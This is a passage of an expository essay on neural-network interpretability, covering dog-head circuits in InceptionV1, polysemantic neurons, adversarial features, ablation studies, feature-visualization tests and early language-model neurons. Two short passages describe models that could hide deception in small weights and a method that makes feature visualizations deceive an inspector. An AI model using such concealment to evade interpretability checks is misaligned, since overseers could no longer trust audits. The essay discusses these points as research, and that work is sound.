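Dog-head detectors are further from the pixels and harder to test. In the talk, Olah asks how we can know that neuron 4b:409, in layer mixed4b, detects dog heads. Its dataset examples are all dog heads, but it might instead detect snouts over a large area, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The optimised picture shows eyes, a snout and fur in an overall arrangement, which suggests a dog-head detector. The arrangement mattered because many researchers believed that image networks register little more than texture. A network could often recognise dogs by checking that fur, eyes and a snout are all present, wherever they are.

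Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects dog heads with a circuit that spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. Three of these layers contain two mirrored sets of units, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. At each step, the units for one direction have negative weights to those for the other, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. Finally, units with positive weights from both sets respond to a dog head whichever way it faces. The team called this last step "unioning over cases". The boundary detectors that ignore which side is blurred combine cases in a similar way.

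The positions of the weights also match the geometry of a dog. Units that respond to a head together with a neck come in left-facing and right-facing versions, and in each version the positive weights from the head detector are only on the side where the head would be. In the final units, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up at the same point either way.

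A much simplified version with made-up numbers shows why this arrangement is better than a check for parts. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one. A snout on the left adds 2 to l, and a snout on the right adds 2 to r. The neck should be on the opposite side from the snout, so a neck on the right adds 2 to l, and a neck on the left adds 2 to r. Eyes in the middle fit both directions and add 1 to each. The two sets of units then inhibit each other, and the last unit adds up what remains:

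L = ReLU(l − r)

R = ReLU(r − l)

H = L + R

In the table below, the jumble has its snout and its neck both on the left.

| Image | l | r | L | R | H | Parts only (l + r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Head facing right | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Jumble of the same parts | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A unit that only adds up the parts gives 6 every time, so it can't tell a dog's head from a jumble of dog parts. H is 4 for a head facing either direction and 0 for the jumble, because the misplaced neck supports the opposite direction from the snout and the two cancel. H behaves a little like XOR ("one or the other, but not both"), as Olah and colleagues say of the real circuit. Without the ReLUs, L and R would always be equal and opposite, and H would be 0 for every image.

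The simplified version fails on a dog that looks straight into the camera, because the evidence for both directions is equal and H would be 0. In the real network the inhibition needn't cancel everything, and Olah and colleagues add in a footnote that eyes, fur and other parts of a head also influence the later head detectors more directly, without going through the left-facing and right-facing units. Suppose the last unit also received half of the parts-only total. The two profiles would then score 7, while the jumble and a frontal view with the same parts would both score 3, so the direct routes would need to take some account of position to tell those two apart. The footnote doesn't give the strength of these routes, and the real detectors' response to a jumble depends on it.

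The team was somewhat surprised that gradient descent had found such a solution. Their explanation rests mainly on the weights, and they planned to test it in a later article by editing the weights. Olah reports one such edit in the talk. When the team removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is good evidence that the detector affects the labels and is specific to one direction. It doesn't test whether the detectors for the two directions need to inhibit each other, which is the more surprising part of the explanation.

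Other research suggests that networks commonly join mirrored views. According to *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, networks trained to recognise objects develop units in their last few layers that respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face, as do neurons in one area of the macaque brain. This supports the final step of the dog-head circuit, where the left-facing and right-facing pathways join. But a unit could respond equally to both profiles without separate pathways leading to it.

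### A cat-and-car neuron, and cars among the dogs

*Zoom In* also reported a less encouraging finding about 4e:55, a neuron in mixed4e that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Members of the team had already puzzled over its mixture of cats and cars in 2017. The optimised pictures show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things with no common shape, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting a shared feature such as a pair of round shiny objects side by side. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and saw them as a major challenge to their approach, because the weights between them are hard to interpret.

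The other finding suggested where polysemantic neurons come from. In mixed4c, one neuron detects cars, with positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of its grid and from window detectors at the top. Its strong connections to the next layer, mixed4d, go to a number of neurons that seem to be mainly for other things, particularly dogs, rather than to the dedicated car detector one would expect there. Mixed4d also contains the floppy-ear detectors.

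The network had a neuron for cars alone before it mixed cars with dogs, so the mixing is hard to explain as a failure to separate the two. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". They proposed that the network saves neurons by storing the car feature across units that already have another use, and called this superposition. It does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers can still distinguish them. A dog leaning out of a car window would be a harder case. A space with many dimensions has room for far more of these overlapping combinations than there are neurons, and this became the basis of a mathematical theory two years later.

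This made even the dog detectors harder to interpret one neuron at a time. An active dog detector in mixed4d might mean a dog, or it might be one of several neurons that together represent a car. The team hoped to "unfold" a network into one where each neuron has a single meaning, or to train networks that don't mix meanings. They had one clear example of a feature spreading across neurons in this way. Cammarata, who found it with Olah in 2019, wrote in 2026 that he never saw another and that they had misread this one.

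### Do other networks have the same features?

Olah and colleagues had even less evidence for universality. A convincing test, they wrote, would carefully describe several features, show that the same features (and not merely correlated ones) form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. In 2020 they had evidence for only a couple of low-level features. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet (the 2012 contest winner), VGG19 and a residual network, as well as in InceptionV1. Some had also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. They suspected that universality was true, but said that these features might be the exception.

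The following year, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* came closer to the test they had described. In InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, the detectors appear between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. The researchers also analysed the incoming weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the residual network, and each time they found a fine-texture component and a coarse-texture component in opposite arrangements. For this feature, the circuit recurs along with the detector. But the feature is early and simple, and nobody had made a similar comparison for the dog-head circuit. That circuit also seems less likely to recur, because InceptionV1 had to tell apart 120 dog breeds and most networks don't.

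*Zoom In* also suggested that if artificial networks could predict a feature that biologists then found in animals, this would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told the team that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) describes visual neurons similar to these detectors. Each neuron responds to two neighbouring parts of the visual field, with a different level of detail in each. The match isn't exact, because the neuron responds to a texture in one part wherever its elements lie but requires a precise arrangement in the other, and InceptionV1's detectors have no such division.

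### The weights that nobody had explained

Even for the curve detectors, the team's best-understood neurons, the explanation covered the large weights and left out many small ones, which can matter in total. Suppose a neuron has 20 inputs with weights of 0.5 and 1,000 with weights of 0.01, and every input has an activation of 1. The 20 large weights contribute 10 to the sum, and so do the 1,000 small ones. In practice, many small weights have opposite signs and partly cancel, but nobody can tell how much by looking only at the large ones.

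When the article appeared, some readers who worked on AI safety worried that researchers could become very good at explaining 95 per cent of a network's weights while the remaining 5 per cent contained the part that mattered most. They were less concerned about image classifiers than about future systems that might deceive people or pursue goals of their own. A short list of well-understood features could give false reassurance about such systems.

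One answer was to rebuild a network from only the parts researchers understand and measure its performance. If it performs almost as well as the original, the unexplained weights can't be contributing much to ordinary performance. The handwritten curve detectors are a small version of this experiment. But the rebuilt network could match the original on ordinary inputs and still behave differently in rare situations, which matter most to people worried about deception. Another reply was that something as complex as deception would be unlikely to end up scattered over tiny weights by chance, so a network would have to be actively hiding it. Others were less sure, because image networks were already known to rely on patterns too faint for people to see, even though nothing had hidden them. It was unclear how much of a network's behaviour could depend on such patterns.

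## How well the image evidence held up, 2018 to 2026

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested how well an image network can do using only patterns too faint for people to see. They worked with adversarial examples, which are photos that someone has altered so slightly that they look unchanged, although a network now labels them wrongly. Most researchers had treated these mistakes as defects. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the alterations add real information about the other class, and they built a training set to find out:

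1. Take a photo, say of a dog, and pick another class, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network labels the photo "cat".
3. File the photo under "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on nothing but such photos, and test it on unaltered photos with the correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the new network got 63.3 per cent right. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and training on the original photos gives 95.3 per cent. In a harder version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A network that relied on visible features would then call real dogs cats, but this one still got 43.7 per cent right.

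Ilyas and colleagues define the difference between the two kinds of pattern mathematically. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let f(x) be the value of some feature in photo x:

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

usefulness under attack = average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that any permitted small change δ can produce

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) argues that tails and ears are "no more natural to a classifier" than anything else that predicts the label equally well. In an invented example, an ear feature's usefulness for predicting the label might drop from 0.8 to 0.6 under attack, while a faint pattern's drops from 0.8 to −0.5. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness without an attack, so it does not favour the ear. The paper also criticises feature visualization, because the steps that make its pictures look natural can hide patterns that the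 network uses.

Two critics found limits to this result. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns, so some adversarial examples may simply be defects. Gabriel Goh, a co-author of the curve-detector studies, found that a little visible information leaks into the first of the two training sets and can account for a small part of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge both findings. The faint patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are entangled with visible features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image and did well above chance on most of the images.

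None of these replies removes the main problem for the dog example, which is that a network can learn a good deal from patterns that names like "floppy ear" don't cover. The experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary network's decisions depend on those patterns.

### Texture, small patches and the arrangement of parts

A network that recognises dogs by their fur alone isn't assembling a dog from its parts. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks then sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories. Excluding answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent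 of the time, InceptionV1 31.2 per cent, and ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, 22.1 per cent. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

The bias comes largely from the training photos. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. This network classified by shape 81 per cent of the time. Its top five guesses also included the right class for 82.6 per cent of ordinary photos, though it had not been trained on any. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photos scored only 16.4 per cent by the same measure on the repainted images.

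*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed that a network can classify most ImageNet photos with little information about how their parts are arranged. The paper's network, BagNet, scores each small square patch of a photo separately for every class, then averages the scores. It ignores where the patches are, so it can't tell a dog's head from the same patches in a different order. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right class was among its top five guesses for 87.6 per cent of photos. With patches of 17 by 17, it matched the accuracy of the 2012 ImageNet contest winner.

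The patches that most influenced BagNets' classifications were often easy to name. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks. They recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch for photos. So a network can rely on nameable parts without using their arrangement, and some of those parts may not even belong to the animal.

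BagNets ignore how the parts of an image are arranged, by design. To see whether standard networks do the same, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photos in a way that kept local detail but destroyed the overall shape. The accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network at the time, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. When they masked several parts of a photo at once, VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

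The dog-head circuit that Olah's team published in 2020 counts against the strongest form of the texture view, since its weights depend on where the snout and neck are. But the circuit is in InceptionV1, and when that network's answers matched either shape or texture, more than two-thirds matched texture. Both findings can be true if the network computes the arrangement of a head but gives more weight to fur when it picks a label. In that case, the circuit is good evidence that the network combines parts into wholes, but it doesn't reliably explain why a particular photo got its label.

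### Removing the units that are easy to name

Another way to find out whether a unit matters is to turn it off, which researchers call ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three networks and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (average for its top class − average for all other classes) / (average for its top class + average for all other classes)

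A unit whose average response is 3 to beagles and 1 to everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5, and a unit that responds only to beagles scores 1. If networks depended on units that are easy to label, removing the most selective units should harm them most.

The image networks tested did not depend more on their selective units than on other units. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, though this came mostly from the early layers. In an ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units, or making optimised pictures for single units, "may be misleading".

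They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A curve detector is easy to name but not very selective for any class, because curves appear in photos of almost everything. The result therefore applies more directly to a "beagle unit" than to a detector for ears or curves.

Bau and Zhou, who had earlier scored units against labelled images, replied with two colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2018). They repeated the ablations but measured accuracy for each class separately. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15 per cent. Removing a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 per cent. Overall accuracy hides such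 losses because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

For more than half the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit cut accuracy on at least one class by over 10 per cent. Picking the worst of 365 classes will always turn up some large drops, but chance doesn't explain why the bed unit affected bedrooms and the waterfall unit affected waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Removing the five most important units for a class cut its accuracy by about 28 per cent on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. These results are some of the best evidence that nameable units affect labels, and they explain what Morcos's team had found.

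*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a limit of ablation, which can show that a trained network depends on a unit but not that the network had to develop such units to perform well. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. Reducing selectivity mostly did little harm to performance, and some networks improved. So the bed unit may be how one network happens to recognise bedrooms, and another might recognise them just as well without such a unit.

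Also in 2020, Morcos and Leavitt argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on pictures that feel like explanations. They cited tests of heatmaps meant to show which pixels mattered to a network. Some methods produced nearly the same heatmap after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. They also showed how to turn a vague claim about neurons into one that a test could disprove. For example, if single curve neurons matter, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it more. If the network instead stores curves in combinations of neurons, removing a combination should reduce accuracy more than removing any one neuron.

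By then, Olah's team had said that claims about circuits should be falsifiable, and had tested the curve detectors in seven ways. The team's removal of the right-facing dog detector is close to what *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* recommends. But that was one edit to one circuit, and most named units in InceptionV1 have not been tested this way.

### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

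Morcos and Leavitt also wanted experiments with human participants, and a group in Tübingen was already running one. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, tested InceptionV1 with the optimised pictures from the 2017 work. Participants saw pictures that activate a channel strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then chose which of two new photos would activate it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised pictures and 92 per cent with ordinary photos, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photos. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that looked especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

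The two experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants, but the result for photos held up in later tests. This doesn't make optimised pictures useless. The new images participants chose between were also photos, which probably favoured photos as examples. The task also didn't test whether optimised pictures help people separate what activates a detector from what usually appears with it, as they are supposed to do. For example, someone who mistakes a floppy-ear detector for a dog detector will still correctly choose a photo of a spaniel over a photo of a bus.

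*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) revealed another weakness in the test by replacing the strongly activating photos with ones from the middle of the range. These show almost nothing about the unit, so people should have scored 50 per cent. They scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50, apparently because the weakly activating photos let them rule out one of the answers, and 53.6 per cent on a vision transformer. Scores from this kind of test are therefore somewhat too high, and by different amounts for different networks.

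Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualizations can be made to mislead. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photo or an image being generated by feature visualization. A unit altered this way still responds to feathers in photos, but it responds to something else during feature visualization, so its picture shows a doughnut or even the *Mona Lisa*. Altering every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A company could in principle use the same method to hide something from an inspector.

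Few networks will contain such a trap, so the researchers also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared the activations produced by optimised pictures for its classes with those produced by photos. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for an optimised cat picture were about as different from those for cat photos as from those for photos of aeroplanes or pizza. Similarity to photos of the same class rose only in the last third. The test covered pictures for whole classes, so it doesn't directly show that an optimised picture for a floppy-ear detector in mixed4d has the same problem.

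They also proved that even a perfect optimised picture guarantees very little. It shows where a unit's activation is highest, but two units can have the same highest and lowest points and behave differently everywhere in between. Without further knowledge of the unit, nobody can be sure of predicting its response to a new image better than by guessing halfway between the extremes. People in the Tübingen experiment did predict how real channels would respond from their pictures, so the units that networks actually learn must be more predictable than the worst case the proof allows.

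In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that feature visualization "by itself" would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding", and they recommended checking the pictures it produces against photos. Geirhos and colleagues similarly consider the method useful for exploring a network, but suggest using other evidence to confirm what a unit does.

### Newer vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks and found none easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Larger networks might have been easier because, with more units, they have less need to store several features in each. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The study collected more than 130,000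 answers from over 1,900 people, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. People scored around 80 per cent with photos for all nine networks, but did far worse when the researchers chose test photos with less extreme activations.

Part of the difference between networks may come from the flaw in the test. ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and a vision transformer 80. After Colin and colleagues subtracted the scores people get with uninformative examples, the transformer had about 27 points and ResNet-50 about 23.

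Their own study, from May 2026, compared six vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Two were trained on human class labels. The other four were foundation models, trained on huge collections for general use. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions. Because many neurons in such models are polysemantic, the researchers tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Participants saw a feature's optimised picture and nine photos with heatmaps. Then, instead of choosing between two photos, they either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photo or described the feature in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, 50 is chance for the clicks, and agreement measures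 how similar different people's descriptions were.

| Model | Learned from | Click score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | class labels | 86 | 0.519 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the labelled model of the same size. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, but their clicks were least accurate there. The best-scoring models tended to have features that respond in small, well-defined areas. The comparison may favour the two labelled models, because the researchers chose features by their importance for ImageNet classes, which those models had learned to separate.

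Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how capable a model is, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlations between interpretability and performance on classification and image segmentation were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, though with so small a sample even −0.77 was not statistically significant. More capable models could still be harder to interpret.

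Other work on vision transformers is more encouraging. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 features labelled by hand, taken from every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a model trained on labelled images. One feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals. The model trained on labelled images also has curve detectors that together cover all angles, much like InceptionV1's. This is better evidence that features recur than the comparisons of 2020, because a transformer's design is very different from InceptionV1's. However, these features were combinations of neurons, and in blind ratings both the researchers and 16 non-experts found them clearly easier to interpret than single neurons. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some responded to things like the narrow space between two objects.

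Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, sorted DINOv2's activations into 32,000 concepts. Many ImageNet classes depend on a pair of these concepts. One responds to the object, such as a rabbit, and the other responds everywhere except on the rabbit, but only if the image contains one. On a heatmap, the second looks like a background detector. Anyone who named it from the highlighted area would get it wrong, because the rabbit that activates it is outside that area.

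Fel and colleagues also question whether DINOv2's concepts are directions at all. Their method assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, so it would return directions whether or not the network uses them. They propose that the network instead builds its activations from weighted averages of reference points. An activation can move further and further along a direction, which would mean more and more "rabbit". But the weights in an average add up to one, so more of one reference point means less of the others, and a concept is more like a region with borders. If this is right, a list of directions could still be a useful approximation, but it would not always make sense to ask how much "ear" an activation contains.

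### Why expect a "wet nose" unit?

In *Bigger than a Blackbox*, Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, argues that the search for meaningful nodes is misguided. Hill imagines a successful dog classifier whose nodes don't match a wet nose, ears or fur, and asks why anyone expected them to. People may not know how they recognise a dog themselves, and perhaps go by its gait or the tilt of its head. Hill compares the expected features to the blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm that Western societies once used to explain personality, which nobody would expect a network to rediscover.

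This is right as a warning about what to assume. Nothing in the mathematics of training requires an ear unit, and Ilyas and colleagues make the same point about tails and ears. But researchers can check whether a given network has one. In InceptionV1, they found channels for floppy ears, fur and snouts, which is most of Hill's list. Randomly mixing the channels in the layer that Bau and colleagues tested removed most matches with human concepts, so the matches are not just an accident of looking hard enough.

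Human labels explain part of this, because people distinguish many of ImageNet's breeds by features that anyone can see. Hill makes a similar argument about language networks, which unsurprisingly reproduce human categories because they learn from text that people wrote. The higher scores of the transformers trained with labels also fit this explanation. But labels can't explain all of it, because DINOv2 was trained without them and still developed concepts for rabbits, the outlines of objects and the shadows that indicate depth. Some of these concepts may come from the photos themselves, since people usually photograph things they have words for.

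Hill's objection is stronger against the idea that networks contain only familiar parts. Networks also use an angler's fingers to recognise a fish, have single neurons that respond to both cats and cars, and respond to everything in a picture except the rabbit. A researcher who looked only for noses, ears and fur would have found some of them in InceptionV1 and could easily have mistaken them for the whole explanation.

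## Looking for the same kind of neuron in language models, 2015 to 2023

Researchers were finding nameable units in language models while the methods for image networks were still taking shape. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained small models to predict the next character of a text, either *War and Peace* or the source code of the Linux operating system. These models were recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network reads one character at a time and carries a list of numbers forward from each character to the next. In the type they examined most closely, the LSTM (long short-term memory), each number in the list sits in a memory cell:

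new value = keep × old value + write × proposed value

At every character, the network recomputes "keep" and "write", two numbers between 0 and 1. While "keep" stays near 1 and "write" near 0, a cell holds its value, even over a long stretch of text. A person could set the weights by hand so that a cell remembers whether the text is inside quotation marks, but nobody had shown that training on real text produces such a cell.

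Karpathy and his co-authors coloured passages of text according to the value of each cell, and found several cells that had a recognisable function. One switched on inside quotations. Another started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the line break. In the models trained on code, some cells responded to comments or to the depth of indentation. The quote cell kept track of a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training procedure could only connect characters up to 100 apart. They guessed that such cells first develop on shorter stretches of text and then also work on longer ones.

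This evidence comes from looking at activations. The researchers didn't turn off the quote cell to test whether the model would then fail to close quotations. They compared the LSTM with a model that uses only the previous 20 characters, and the LSTM did better on characters that depend on text further back. So the network uses long-range information, but that information doesn't necessarily come from the named cells. Quotation marks and line lengths are also simple properties, more like the edges an image network detects than like dog ears.

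### The sentiment neuron

Two years later, a team at OpenAI found a unit for something more abstract: whether a review was positive or negative. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte of text, which in English is usually one character. They then trained a simple classifier on the units' values to separate positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that favoured using few units, and found that it relied mostly on a single unit.

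On film reviews, this unit's values fell into two distinct groups. A cut-off on its value classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The researchers also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. At +1 it generated favourable reviews, including one of a hammock, and at −1 it generated mostly complaints, though some contained a positive sentence. This was a more direct test than the floppy-ear detectors in mixed4d had received, because the researchers changed the unit's value and observed the effect on the output.

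The result is weak evidence about the other 4,095 units. The researchers found this one using reviews already labelled as positive or negative, so they were looking for sentiment. The training text also helped, because sentiment affects the wording of almost any product review, much as ear shape helps with dozens of ImageNet classes. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the full set of units scored 95.2 per cent, slightly below the 95.6 per cent of a classifier based on common words and phrases. Radford and colleagues suspected that a network trained on product reviews had learned little about things like hospitality and location.

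### Neurons that respond to both pictures and words

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported neurons in an image network that seemed to be partly about language. The network was the image part of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions and has a separate part for text. One neuron responds to the colour yellow and to pictures of the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Another responds to photos of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the word "spider". InceptionV1, by contrast, has a neuron that responds to photos of faces but hardly responds to drawings of faces or to text. The closest precedent came from neuroscientists, who in 2005 described a cell in a human brain that responded to photos of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

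An ear detector responds to things that look alike, but a CLIP neuron can respond to both a yellow wall and the printed word "banana". These have no shape or colour in common, so the connection between them must be closer to meaning. CLIP's neurons are therefore roughly midway between detectors for parts of a picture and the concepts one might hope to find in a language model. They were still much easier to study than units in a language model, because the inputs were images and researchers could use photos and optimised pictures as before.

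Some of CLIP's neurons respond to dogs. The team built a simple ImageNet classifier that used only about three of CLIP's neurons per class. One dog neuron counted as evidence for several classes, including the Siberian husky, the cocker spaniel and the border collie. The right class was among the classifier's top five guesses for 56.4 per cent of photos, which is poor by normal standards but surprisingly good for so few neurons, especially as CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labels.

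The team judged 76 per cent of a random sample of 50 neurons interpretable. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things that the team could name, and 6 per cent made no sense to them. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. If the network reads words in images, writing a word on a picture should change how the network labels it. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP labelled it an iPod with a probability of 95.5 per cent.

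They also found a neuron that responds most strongly to the flags and names of African countries, but its more common medium-strength responses are mostly to people of African descent. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples would have missed that the neuron responds to ethnicity, which matters a lot when checking a model for bias.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes multimodal neurons in the MLP layers of a transformer trained only on text. When the transformer receives image features as input, these neurons activate on particular features and make related words more likely in the output.

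### Olah's forecast in 2021

By 2021 Olah had left OpenAI to help start Anthropic, and had recently switched to language models. When an interviewer asked whether the work on images would carry over, Olah was optimistic and saw no fundamental reason why it shouldn't, but thought it reasonable for others to doubt it until someone had shown that it worked. The evidence so far was a couple of simple circuits, which had seemed quite easy to reverse-engineer. Olah expected to find features in the MLP layers, since these are made of ordinary neurons. Attention heads were the new element, and the idea of a circuit would have to expand to include them. (Researchers later found heads that copy text from earlier in a passage.)

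Olah worried most about scale. The curve circuit, the largest anyone had carefully understood, had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. A circuit of that size would make up one four-millionth of a model with 200 billion parameters.

Olah had reasons to think the gap might be smaller than it looks. Features often seemed to become clearer as networks got better at their tasks. Repetition can also save a lot of work. The curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, and accounting for this made their circuit about 50 times simpler. Researchers might learn to recognise larger structures first and examine only the worrying parts in detail. If enough depended on it, a thousand people could work on auditing a model. Olah put the chance of success at more than half, but said he was probably a bit too optimistic as the person leading the work.

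The work saved by repetition seems the least likely of these to carry over to language models. A curve can appear at any angle, so an image network needs a detector for each angle, but it isn't clear what the equivalent of rotating "Texas" would be. Olah also worried about polysemantic neurons, and about features spread so thinly over many neurons that checking neurons one at a time would never reveal them. This second worry is close to superposition.

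### Why the image methods work badly on text

Before researchers could trace circuits in a language model, they had to find out what its neurons responded to, and the usual methods from image networks didn't transfer well. Feature visualization depends on changing pixels a little at a time, but there are no intermediate values between one word and another. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) wrote in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* that "discrete symbols are not open to continuous manipulation".

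A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which an optimiser can change gradually, but the result usually lies between real tokens. For example, a made-up model might have just two words, "dog" at the point (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1), and a neuron that outputs max(0, x + y − 1). Gradient ascent can reach (1, 1), where the activation is 1, but no word is at that point, and both real words give an activation of 0. The optimised input therefore doesn't show what text would activate the neuron.

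Poerner and colleagues got around this with a Gumbel softmax layer, which lets each position hold a blend of words during the optimisation and pushes the blend towards a single word. The short phrases they obtained activated the chosen neurons more strongly than the best phrases they found by searching a collection of texts. Even so, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, still considered feature visualization an unsolved problem for language models. Their method adapts one used to attack chatbots. It searches over real tokens for prompts that activate the neuron strongly and are also fluent. The fluency measure serves a similar purpose to the penalty that keeps optimised pictures from turning into static.

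For most of this period, researchers relied on dataset examples, which can't separate what activates a neuron from what merely tends to appear with it. Poerner and her co-authors give an example with no real counterpart in images. If a collection of texts contains hardly any ungrammatical sentences, every top example will be grammatical, and the neuron may seem to depend on grammar when it doesn't.

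Context makes dataset examples harder to interpret too. The letters "die" are a verb in English and an article in German. A neuron might respond to "stop" only after "don't", or to a word only because of something several sentences earlier. A heatmap on a photo can show that a detector responded to the ear, but marking the token where a neuron was active doesn't show which of the preceding tokens made it active. Comparing text examples also takes longer, because most people can see in a few seconds that nine photos all contain floppy ears but have to read nine passages one after another. The passages might share a topic, a point of grammar, a position in the sentence or the word that comes next.

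### One BERT neuron, three meanings

The best-known warning about dataset examples in language models is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), by a team at Google. The team ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT, a transformer that Google had released in 2018, and listed the ones that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, so it looked like a neuron for song titles. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and had nothing to do with songs. Those from a collection of novels described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or a pocket.

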